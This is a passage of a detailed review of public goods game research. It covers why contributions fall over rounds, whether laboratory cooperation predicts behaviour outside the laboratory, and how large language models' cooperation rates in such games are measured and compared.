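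Bayer and colleagues used a similar design at the University of Adelaide and reached a different conclusion. In each of 20 rounds, 60 students picked a number from 0 to 20, knowing only that their earnings depended on this number and on other factors. The number was their contribution in a four-player game with m = 0.4. The students then received full instructions and played the standard game for another 20 rounds.

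The hidden contributions fell from 53% to 36%, about 0.9 percentage points per round. Contributions in the standard game fell significantly faster, and Bayer and colleagues estimated that learning accounted for 41% of that fall. Their learning model described conditional cooperators poorly but other people reasonably well. In the later version of the paper, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), they conclude that the decline is "not a pure artefact of confusion and learning". When they used their estimates to simulate a group of four conditional cooperators, contributions still fell, much as Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations would suggest.

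The 41% may be too low. People who know the payoff formula but misunderstand what it implies could learn faster than people who know nothing, so Bayer and colleagues regard their hidden game as giving a lower bound. Their instructions also warned students that the environment might change over time, which made past earnings a less reliable guide. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) reports a later black-box experiment in which people were told that the formula would stay the same. With three players and m = 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% in 16 rounds, much faster than in Adelaide.

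### When learning should be slow

In that experiment, Burton-Chellew and West also tested whether learning slows down when other people's contributions have a large effect on a player's earnings. They calculated how much of the possible variation in earnings a player controls:

influence = (1 − m)/[(1 − m) + m(n − 1)]

A player loses 1 − m of their endowment by contributing all of it, and gains m(n − 1) times their endowment if everyone else contributes fully. With four players and m = 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or 33%. Influence falls as the group grows or as m rises.

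The game with three players and m = 0.4 has an influence of 43%. Raising m to 0.8 reduces it to 11%, and raising the number of players to 12 instead reduces it to 12%. In these two harder black boxes, contributions were still just over 50% after 16 rounds. In the 2022 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West replaced the hidden human partners with computers that chose at random, and people learned at about the same speed. People can learn in the harder games too, but they need longer. When those games ran for 40 rounds, contributions ended at 31% with m = 0.8 and 27% with 12 players.

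Burton-Chellew and West then collected results from 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in games where players had more influence over their earnings. In ten other games, m was above 1, so contributing everything paid best. Contributions in these games started at about 66% and rose faster when players had more influence. This rise suggests that people had to learn to contribute even when contributing paid, which disappointment with free-riders does not explain.

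Contributions also fell faster in games where players could see what each of the others earned. The players who give least always earn the most, so anyone who sees everyone's contributions and earnings can easily learn that players earn more by giving less. But a player who already knew the others' contributions and understood the payoffs could have worked out the others' earnings, and would have learned nothing from seeing them.

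Burton-Chellew and West also tested several models in which people care about others, and these predicted the pace of the decline less well. But for these models they assumed that the mix of conditional cooperators and free-riders stays the same when m or the group size changes. Baader and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption, and in the inequality-aversion model a higher m turns some free-riders into matchers. That model could therefore also explain why contributions fall more slowly when m is high, but not why group size matters.

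Strategic play could also explain both effects. Isaac and colleagues had calculated that someone who contributes one token breaks even if each of the others gives r = (1 − m)/[m(n − 1)] tokens. Influence equals r/(1 + r), so the two measures always rank games in the same order. A player who understands the payoffs perfectly and contributes to encourage the others should therefore give up sooner in exactly the games where learning is easiest. The black-box experiments show that learning can produce the pattern across the 237 games, but the pattern alone is weak evidence that it did.

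### Earnings without contributions, and contributions without earnings

A more direct test changes what players see. Burton-Chellew and Guérin had 616 people in Lausanne play the standard game for nine rounds, in fixed groups of four with m = 0.4. Everyone received the same payoff instructions. After each round, players in some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what the others had contributed (individually or as a group average), some saw both and some saw neither.

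| Shown after each round | Groups | Fall per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| **Others' contributions** | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| **Own earnings** | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| **Both** | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among people who saw only the others' contributions. They fell faster in the first group, by 1.7 percentage points per round (95% CI 0.6 to 2.7).

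Contributions fell 1.5 points per round faster when players saw both the contributions and their own earnings than when they saw only the contributions (compare the second and last rows). Players who know the contributions can calculate their earnings, so showing the earnings gave them no new information. People who understood the game and were only matching one another should therefore have behaved the same way in both conditions. However, seeing their earnings may have made some people care more about money without teaching them anything.

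Before and after the nine rounds, everyone played one round with computers. Contributions to the computers fell from 41% to between 27% and 35%, and they fell most among people who had seen their earnings. Learning would explain this drop, but disappointment with human partners would not. People still gave the computers more than a quarter of their endowment on average afterwards, which means many either hadn't learned that contributing loses money or were giving out of habit.

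Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster when participants saw the others' contributions than when they saw nothing, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points slower to 2.2 points faster. Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe this effect as negligible. The difference is not significant, but the interval allows for a sizable matching effect. When asked afterward about their motives, 54% of participants said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves and 6% to make more than the others. Another 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% had wanted the group to do well even at their own expense.

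### Starting again

Andreoni's 1988 experiment provided an early argument against the view that contributions fall because people learn that contributing loses money. After contributions had fallen over ten rounds, the experimenter unexpectedly announced that the game would start again, and contributions rose, which is called the restart effect. People who had learned this lesson should not have gone back to contributing. In the 1995 paper, Andreoni attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness" instead. In this account, people stop giving because others have let them down, and a new start gives them a reason to try again.

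Burton-Chellew tested this reading in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (2022). Contributions still rose after the restart among participants who knew that their partners were computers replaying human decisions and could not respond. When people played with other humans but nobody could see what anyone contributed, the rise disappeared. Burton-Chellew concludes that the restart effect comes from both strategy and confusion. People give more after a restart partly because they hope to influence their partners, and some do so even when the partners are computers.

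The simple learning rule still has trouble explaining the restart effect, because a player who only compares the last two rounds has no reason to change course when the experimenter announces a new game. But a player who mistakenly believes that contributing pays if enough others join in might stop when the others don't, and try again when a new game begins. Such a player is both confused about the payoffs and responding to what others do.

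Another test is to rearrange the groups. Fischbacher and Gächter cite experiments in which high contributors were grouped together, away from free-riders, and contributions largely held steady. This fits conditional cooperation well. But Burton-Chellew and West warn that regrouping can change the best choice, because even selfish players have a reason to contribute if they know it gets them into a better group.

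### How much each mechanism explains

The Lausanne figures give a rough idea of how much each kind of information matters. Contributions fell by 3.4 points per round when people saw both their earnings and the others' contributions, as they usually do. Of this, 1.0 point, or 29%, would have happened without feedback, perhaps because people reread the instructions or thought longer about the game. If people already see the others' contributions, showing them their earnings too increases the decline by 1.5 points per round, or 44% of the total. If earnings are added first, they increase it by 2.6 points, or 76%, and also showing the others' contributions doesn't increase it further. The 44% estimate is close to the 41% that Bayer and colleagues attributed to learning, though they calculated theirs differently and both are imprecise.

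Learning from earnings therefore probably explains a substantial part of the decline, but the case that it explains all of it is weak. It does not easily account for the restart effect or the conditional cooperators in Adelaide. It also does not explain why contributions fell more slowly in the longer games that Isaac and colleagues ran, since people in the black-box experiments learned at about the same pace in short and long games. People clearly do match each other's contributions, but it is harder to say how much of this comes from fairness, because confused people match too.

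The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. Suppose four people each give 10 tokens until one of them learns that giving nothing pays more. The other three always give the average of what their partners gave in the previous round. They each give 10 tokens in the round when the first person stops, then 6.7, then 4.4, then 3.0. Without the learning, the group's average would have stayed at 10, and without the matching, it would have dropped to 7.5 and stayed there. The fall below 7.5 requires both, so it cannot be divided between them.

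## Whether contributions predict behaviour outside the laboratory

Most people who run these games hope to learn about things like charity, taxes and shared forests. External validity is the extent to which a laboratory result holds in such settings. For contributions, it can mean either that people who give more in the game also do more for others elsewhere, or that a change that raises giving in the game, such as letting players talk, also raises it elsewhere.

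Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carl play a public goods game and also volunteer to clean a local park. Here are their contributions, with two imaginary records of their volunteering:

| | Ann | Bob | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tokens contributed** | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| **Hours volunteered per month, first record** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Hours volunteered per month, second record** | 2 | 4 | 2 |

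In the first record, contributions perfectly predict who volunteers more, so the claim about people is true. The claim about changes would still be false if talking raised everyone's contribution by 4 tokens but a meeting about the park had no effect on volunteering because the volunteers already talk every week. In the second record, contributions and hours are uncorrelated, so the claim about people is false. The claim about changes would still be true if talking added 4 tokens to each contribution and a meeting added an hour to each person's volunteering.

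An employer using the game to pick cooperative staff would rely on the claim about people, while a council deciding whether to hold the meeting would rely on the claim about changes. Neither claim requires people to be as generous outside the laboratory as inside it.

### Reasons to expect a difference

The best-known critique is by two economists at the University of Chicago, Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* They assume that a person chooses an action *a* to maximise

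U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, M is how right or wrong the action feels, v is the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is how closely others scrutinise it.

In the standard game with m = 0.4, keeping a token earns a player 0.6 more than contributing it. Suppose keeping it feels as bad to her as losing 0.8 when an experimenter is recording the choice, but only as bad as losing 0.3 when nobody is watching. She will contribute in the laboratory and keep the money when unobserved, even though her preferences are the same in both places.

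Levitt and List name five things besides money that affect behaviour in experiments: moral considerations, scrutiny, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. Much of their evidence on scrutiny comes from the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with a passive recipient. In one experiment, 46% of people gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, compared with 16% when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result.

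List also studied sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't oblige them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know that anyone was studying them. There, card quality was barely related to price unless a dealer's reputation was at stake.

Context can affect behaviour even when the experimenter provides none. The Orma, one of 15 small-scale societies in a comparative project, recognised the public goods game as similar to *harambee*, their custom of contributing to a new road or school, and gave generously. People with such customs may be playing a different game from the one the experimenter designed. Stakes can also matter. In one experiment, raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20% of the money, but in another, a smaller increase,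 to $40, made no perceptible difference.

The evidence on who takes part is less clear. Dealers who refused to join List's laboratory experiment later treated buyers somewhat worse at the show, but the difference was not significant. In a set of dictator games, students who had volunteered gave less than students who played because their class was asked to. If experiments attracted unusually generous people, one would expect the volunteers to give more.

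Most of these reasons concern how much people give. If being watched adds 4 tokens to everyone's contribution, the average is misleading, but the ranking of players doesn't change. Scrutiny undermines the claim that contributions show who is more cooperative only if some people respond to it more than others, because differences in contributions then partly reflect how much each person wants to impress the experimenter.

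### Camerer's reply

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises a published reply by the economist Colin Camerer. He argued that the five factors matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them to imitate a particular setting. The exception is observation, which the rules protecting participants usually require. Camerer knew of no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a specific setting had failed to predict behaviour there.

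Camerer also argued that someone evaluating a policy needs results that hold where the policy will apply, but that someone looking for general principles need not ask whether "the lab generalizes to the field".

Kessler and Vesterlund accept much of this argument but reject its last step, because a principle that applied only in laboratories would not be general. They think both sides had been arguing about the wrong thing. Most experiments test whether a change raises or lowers an outcome, and few experimenters expect the size of the effect to be the same elsewhere. The direction carries over only if it is the same across the relevant range and nothing that differs outside the laboratory reverses it.

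According to *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2012), the critics originally argued that laboratory experiments can be trusted to find the direction of an effect but not to give precise estimates. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) defends laboratory work against economists who now prefer to do everything in the field. The share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000. List argues that a laboratory experiment measures a different quantity from a field experiment whose subjects don't know they are being studied, so a gap between their results doesn't mean that either is wrong. He still warns policymakers against treating the two as interchangeable. For example, a city cannot assume that a tax break on donations will strongly increase giving just because lowering the price of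 generosity does so in a dictator game.

### Whether the direction of an effect carries over

Some directional results also appear outside the laboratory. Laboratory experiments found that women's giving responds less than men's to the price of giving. Kessler and Vesterlund report the same difference in how annual donations respond to donors' tax rates and in how restaurant tips respond to the cost of tipping.

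In an all-pay charity auction, everyone pays their bid, including the losers. Theory and laboratory experiments both suggested that this format would raise more than the alternatives, but in field experiments it raised less. Many potential donors stayed out of the auction, an option laboratory participants did not have.

Kessler and Vesterlund attribute this reversal to a missing feature of the decision, which a better laboratory experiment could include, rather than to laboratory methods in general. They know of no case in which the differences between laboratory and field that Levitt and List emphasise, such as scrutiny, reversed an effect. This defence of laboratories is fair, but it is less useful to a charity that has to choose an auction format before anyone has discovered which feature was missing.

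The same problem affects public goods games, because their players can't opt out either. The effect of raising m is one of the best-established findings in repeated games, but it almost vanished when Struwe and colleagues had people decide only once. If the effect can weaken that much between two laboratory games, a charity making a single appeal has little reason to count on it.

Laboratory and field experiments can also explain each other's results. Several field experiments have found that donors respond to information about what earlier donors gave. This looks like conditional cooperation, but donors might instead take a large gift as a sign that the charity is good. It is hard to vary a charity's quality in the field, so Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested this explanation in a laboratory. Letting people give one after another raised contributions when the value of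 the public good was uncertain, but not when everyone knew it. In the field, new donors respond more to information about earlier gifts than regular donors do, which also suggests that they use it to judge quality. Some of what looks like conditional cooperation among donors may therefore come from judging quality, which plays no part in the standard game because everyone knows what a contribution is worth.

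### Comparing the same people in both places

To test whether people's contributions predict their behaviour outside the laboratory, researchers have to observe the same people in both settings. Levitt and List describe two early attempts. In one, students who had never given to two charities gave them 60% of their money during an experiment. In the other, a measure of altruism from a public goods game had little correlation with donations to an organisation that plants trees in cities.

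In one experiment, students cooperated in a laboratory game about sharing costs, but other students from the same university showed no sign of cooperating when they shared a real restaurant bill. Because different students took part in each version, the experiment compares only average levels of cooperation and can't show whether the students who cooperated more in the game would also have cooperated more at the restaurant.

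*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) reports a more systematic comparison. According to a 2015 working paper of the same title, each participant came to a laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven one-shot games, including a public goods game with four players, £10 each and m = 0.5. On the third, they did an unrelated task. On the way out, each met one of five situations the researchers had arranged, in which they could give money or help someone.

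Behaviour in the games did not significantly explain what people did on the way out or what they said they had done in the past. But each participant met only one of the five situations, so each comparison used only part of the sample and a single act of kindness.

*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports the main figures from Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's review of earlier research. In that review, 39.7% of the reported correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. At that level, one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. If both measures follow a bell curve and you pick two people at random, the one who gave more in the game will also be more prosocial outside it about 54% of the time.

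The 39.7% is harder to interpret because it depends on how many people took part in each study. If the true correlation is 0.14, a study with 100 participants has about a 28% chance of finding a significant result, and it would need about 400 participants for an 80% chance. Many nonsignificant results are therefore to be expected if the relationship is weak. However, the average may be too high. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that researchers are more likely to submit positive results and that journals are more likely to accept them. Researchers who find no correlation can also conclude that the game was not meant to predict that behaviour.

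### What measurement error does to a correlation

A single contribution is a noisy measure of how cooperative a person is. They might have given more on another day, or less if they had read the instructions more carefully. A single decision about whether to donate is noisy too, since someone who walks past a collector may be late for a train. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them.

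The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects stable differences between people. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure).

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation in each is error, and a true correlation of 0.4 would be observed as 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.2. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.14 would imply a true correlation of 0.28. If the true correlation were 0.6, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.23 to produce an observed correlation of 0.14.

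Averaging several measurements improves reliability because some of the errors cancel out. The average of k similar measurements, each with reliability r, has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Eight measurements, each with a reliability of 0.5, give an average with a reliability of 0.89. In the example, averaging eight games would raise the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.27, and averaging eight field behaviours as well would raise it to 0.36.

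Psychologists at a Belgian university tried this with 178 students. Each student played eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, in which players decide how much to take from a shared pool. The students also answered questions on 12 kinds of prosocial behaviour. Some were close to real decisions, such as whether to register as a blood donor and leave a name and address, while others concerned past donations, recycling or activism. The average correlations were:

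| | One game, one behaviour | Eight games, one behaviour | Eight games, all behaviours combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| **Commons dilemma** | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The reliability formula explains the first step almost exactly. Eight prisoner's dilemmas together had a reliability of 0.80, which implies about 0.33 for each one, so combining them should raise a correlation from 0.11 to 0.17. A contribution measures a person's cooperation more reliably than a choice between two options does. The eight public goods games had a combined reliability of 0.96, or 0.75 each, so repeating them should add little. The larger gain came from combining the behaviours measured outside the laboratory.

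A correlation of 0.28 is twice the average in the earlier research, but it leaves over 90% of the variation unexplained. Correcting for the remaining error would raise it only to about 0.32 for the public goods game and 0.35 for the prisoner's dilemma. These figures may also be too high, because the students reported their own behaviour just before playing, and someone who had claimed to be helpful may have wanted to act accordingly. A questionnaire about imaginary divisions of money predicted the reported behaviour better than any of the games, with a correlation of 0.35.

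High reliability doesn't guarantee that a game measures cooperation. A player who misunderstands the payoffs may make the same mistake in all eight versions. Averaging the results would preserve that mistake and make the measure look dependable.

The commons dilemma predicted much less than the public goods game, which is puzzling because the two games had similar incentives and the commons dilemma was nearly as reliable (0.93). Giving and taking also produced different results in Denmark, where Fosgaard and colleagues found no link between political attitudes and contributions when people gave to a common pool. When people took from the pool instead, those on the left cooperated significantly more than those on the right. Changing the wording can therefore change which people look cooperative, even if the payoffs stay the same.

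### Making the game resemble the situation

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tried to improve predictions by making dictator games more like real life. They added features of charitable giving step by step. The recipient became someone in real need instead of another student, participants earned the money they divided, and they met the recipient face to face.

A few days later, the participants came back for an unrelated session and received €15 in notes and coins that let them donate almost any amount. On their way out, they had to cross a square where a woman in a university T-shirt was collecting for a charity. Some weeks later, they got an email with a link to information about volunteering.

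The more features the game shared with the collection, the better it predicted who would donate. Wang and Navarro-Martinez call the increase dramatic, but the added features did not help predict who would click on the link. A game can apparently become a good measure of how people respond to someone collecting donations without becoming a better measure of kindness in general.

A remaining question is which situations the standard public goods game should predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used social preference games without any field data. Of these, 34 mentioned at least one real-life setting to which the results might apply, but only nine of the 34 used public goods games. Of those nine, three mentioned the design of pay or penalty schemes, three mentioned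 teams, and two mentioned charity.

The ranking covers too few papers to mean much, but it does show that researchers often test these games against donations, which are easy to observe. People who use public goods games are at least as likely to have workplaces in mind, though, and a low correlation with donations is weak evidence about whether contributions predict how someone behaves in a team.

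Surveys provide similar evidence. Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026), in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, asked 259 students in Verona what they would do in an imaginary prisoner's dilemma, and at least a week later had them play one for money. The two games had different payoffs and descriptions, but over 70% of the students stayed in the same category, such as conditional cooperator or free-rider. Their answers about this nearly identical imaginary choice best predicted who would cooperate conditionally for money. General questions about altruism, returning favours and social norms predicted this weakly or not at all.

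### Where games have predicted behaviour

The working paper by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez reviews 26 earlier comparisons, of which seven found significant correlations, five found none and 14 had mixed findings. One of the seven, by Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010), measured conditional cooperation among members of 49 groups in Ethiopia that each looked after a shared forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and conditional cooperators spent more time guarding the forest against overuse.

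Two features of the study made a positive result more likely. Participants faced a social dilemma together every day in managing the forest, so the game resembled the situation it was supposed to predict. The researchers also compared groups, and averaging over a group's members cancels out some of the error in each person's choices. The result does not show that an individual's contribution predicts that individual's behaviour. It also does not establish whether cooperative people made their groups well run or whether living in a well-run group taught them that cooperation is worth returning.

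Nosenzo and co-authors measured costly cooperation among 645 trainee truck drivers with a prisoner's dilemma, and used it to predict how each driver cooperated on the job. They conclude that such predictions can work when people associate similar social roles and norms with the game and the job. This fits the results from the square, where the game predicted only the one of the two behaviours that it resembled.

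A much larger study under way in Denmark, registered in *Pre-analysis plan* (Fosgaard, 2026), links the choices of 2,291 adults in a 2008 public goods experiment to official records of their later lives. The results are not out yet. Bauer, Fosgaard and Madsen wrote the full plan before looking at any correlations. It covers family life, careers, income and wealth, COVID-19 testing and vaccination, and crime. They expect people who cooperated more to have more stable families, higher incomes, more tests and vaccinations, and fewer convictions. They will treat charitable donations and electric cars as exploratory outcomes.

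The study avoids several weaknesses of earlier ones. It uses official records, which don't depend on what people say about themselves and cover behaviour that nobody was observing for an experiment. The researchers have also committed to a list of outcomes. They know how well each participant understood the game, so they can check whether contributions predict more among those who understood it. But the game was played in a single session, which makes contributions a noisy measure, and many of the outcomes are only loosely related to cooperation. High earners, for example, may contribute more or less for reasons unrelated to kindness, so the plan includes controls for cognitive ability and personality.

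Statistical significance will be a poor measure of how useful the game is. With 2,291 people, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.06, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation in an outcome. Bauer and colleagues also don't plan to formally correct for testing five groups of outcomes. If contributions predicted none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

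## How much language models contribute

Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and have reported cooperation rates from 0% to 100%. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, cooperated almost always in one study and almost never in another, so the rates mean little without the details of the instructions the researchers gave.

### From a prompt to a cooperation rate

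Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used one of the simplest procedures. In their prompt, the model is in a group with three other participants, and everyone starts with 100 points. Option A is to contribute all 100 points to a project that doubles them and splits them evenly, and Option B is to keep them. Everything else, including any future interaction, is described as uncertain. A program searches the reply for "Option A" or "Option B", and another language model identifies the choice if the reply is more complicated. They ran each prompt 100 times and calculated the cooperation rate as the share of replies in which the model chose Option A.

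The replies differ because a model draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. A hundred replies are therefore repeated choices by one player rather than single choices by a hundred players, as in an experiment with a hundred students. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are and works like μ in the logit model of noisy choice. If a single word determines the decision, a model that contributes 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 would contribute 84% of the time at 0.5 and 99% of the time at 0.2. A rate close to 0% or 100% can therefore come from a fairly modest tendency to choose one option, combined with a low temperature.

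To run a repeated game, researchers add a record of the earlier rounds to the prompt and ask the model for its next move. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) found that models did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which reward self-interest, but poorly in games that require coordination. GPT-4 defected for the rest of a game after its partner defected once, much like the Grim strategy.

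The other players can be copies of the model, different models, or simple programs that follow fixed strategies such as Grim or Tit-for-Tat. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used all three across 25 models and 38 games. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026), each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code that played the game. This makes groups of hundreds practical and lets researchers read a strategy before anyone uses it.

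A model that expects its copies to choose as it does could contribute purely to earn more, a problem that human experiments rarely have. In Li and Shirado's game, four copies bound to give the same answer each end up with 200 points if they all contribute and 100 if they all keep. Za, Panos and Cuhel tested seven leading models in over 200,000 decisions and found that expecting the other player to choose alike affected cooperation more than whether that player was a copy. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy.

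### Points that nobody can spend

Experimenters pay people so that contributing costs them money. A language model receives no payment, and the points in its prompt are worth nothing once the run ends, so its contribution is not evidence that it would give up anything of value. The nearest human equivalent is an unpaid survey like the Hungarian one, but even those respondents could imagine what the money would be worth to them.

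Payment also gives people a reason to care about their own earnings, so economists can call contributing nothing the selfish choice. Li and Shirado's prompt doesn't give the model a goal. If the goal were to maximize its own points, the model should keep them (Option B), but if it were to maximize the group's total, the model should contribute them (Option A). Researchers can measure how often a model misjudges which choice earns it the most, but they can't call a contribution an error until they specify the model's goal.

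### Recalculating the return

Most of these studies report a multiplier instead of m, so their games look more alike than they are. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first joined one of two groups, only one of which let members punish and reward each other. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split among its members, so m was 1.6 divided by the number of copies in the group. A copy that was alone in its group had m = 1.6 and earned the most by contributing everything.

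*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used three players and three multipliers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used the common four-player game with m = 0.4. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026), two models shared a pot that grew by 30%.

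| Study | Players | Multiplier | m | Social dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Li and Shirado** | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| **Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues** | 2 to 7 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 0.23 | Yes |
| **Huynh and colleagues** | 3 | 1.1, 2.0, 2.9 | 0.37, 0.67, 0.97 | Yes |
| **Teo** | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| **Potter and colleagues** | 2 | 1.3 | 0.65 | Yes |
| **Affonso, as worded** | 4 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.125, 0.075 | No |
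| **Affonso, as named** | 4 | 3.2, 2.0, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same three games. Affonso's supplement gives them MPCRs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, but says that total contributions "are multiplied by MPCR and shared equally". Taken literally, this means a token contributed in the first game becomes 0.8 tokens, and each of the four players gets 0.2. The group then loses a fifth of every token contributed, and even a player who cares only about the others' total gains can give them just 0.6 tokens by contributing one. If the program instead pays each player the MPCR times the total, as the name "marginal per capita return" implies, all three games are ordinary social dilemmas. The payoff function in the published code should show which version the models played. Until someone checks it, these contributions shouldn't be compared with human ones.

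The rate Affonso reports for each model is an average over these three games and seven others. Four are prisoner's dilemmas. The one called "mild" has payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which give a K of 0.25. That is the lowest K of the four, so by that index its conflict is the most severe. In another game, players choose whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of them go. Neither option dominates, so the game doesn't meet Dawes's definition, and neither option is obviously the cooperative one.

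Potter and colleagues found that pairs of models with similar internal representations of text tend to score higher in cooperative games, but their public goods game scores players by their final money rather than their contributions. If one player contributes $100 and the other keeps $100, the keeper ends the round with $165 and the contributor with $65. Each would have had $130 if both had contributed, so the highest individual score in a round goes to a free-rider.

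Huynh and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 6 each if both choose Option A and 2 each if both choose Option B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. B is the uncooperative choice if these numbers are rewards, but A is if they are penalties. The paper calls the numbers payoffs and ranks them as rewards, but it counts A as defection and reports the results as total penalties. Anyone reusing the cooperation rates would need to confirm that the models also interpreted the numbers as penalties.

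### Differences between models and versions

Affonso's rates run from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows some of them, along with how often each model cooperated right after the other player had cooperated or defected:

| Model | Opponents | All rounds | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Fixed strategies | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
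| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Fixed strategies | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5.4** | Fixed strategies | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Fixed strategies | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| **GPT-5.3** | Fixed strategies | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | Models and fixed strategies | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Models and fixed strategies | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | Models and fixed strategies | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
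| **GPT-5 Nano** | Models and fixed strategies | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of these models are conditional cooperators, as the term is used for people, so their overall cooperation rates depend heavily on their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies, which cooperated in 72% of the rounds it responded to. Claude Haiku 4.5 also faced other models, and its opponents cooperated in 50%. If Opus had responded in the same way to Haiku's mix of opponents, it would have cooperated in about 54% of rounds, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 32 percentage points to 14. This adjustment may be too large, because opponents such as Tit-for-Tat cooperate more when the model does. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated with any opponent, so the mix it faced cannot explain its low rate.

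Affonso concludes that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI models and rose across generations of Google's, but the larger models don't follow these trends. Among small models that faced similar opponents, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Among the larger models, GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Each large model played each game against each strategy only once, so their rates are uncertain by 6 to 10 percentage points either way.

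GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in these studies, and all were available by April 2026. Versions released a few months apart have differed by more than 20 points, so these rates don't reliably predict those of later models.

The prompts specified a game of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to 1.5%. Experienced human players in Embrey and colleagues' games also stopped cooperating near the end. Claude Opus 4.6, however, cooperated about as often in the tenth round (57%) as in the ninth (56%). Affonso suggests that such models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not be applying backward induction. A player that copies its opponent's last move and ignores the round number would produce the same result.

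Affonso compares the models with the 37% average that Mengel found for human prisoner's dilemmas, most of which people played only once with each partner. Embrey and colleagues' easier eight-round game is a closer match for a ten-round game of known length, and people cooperated in about 50% to 60% of its rounds. Compared with that, a cooperation rate of 71.5% is high but much less unusual.

### One model, several rates

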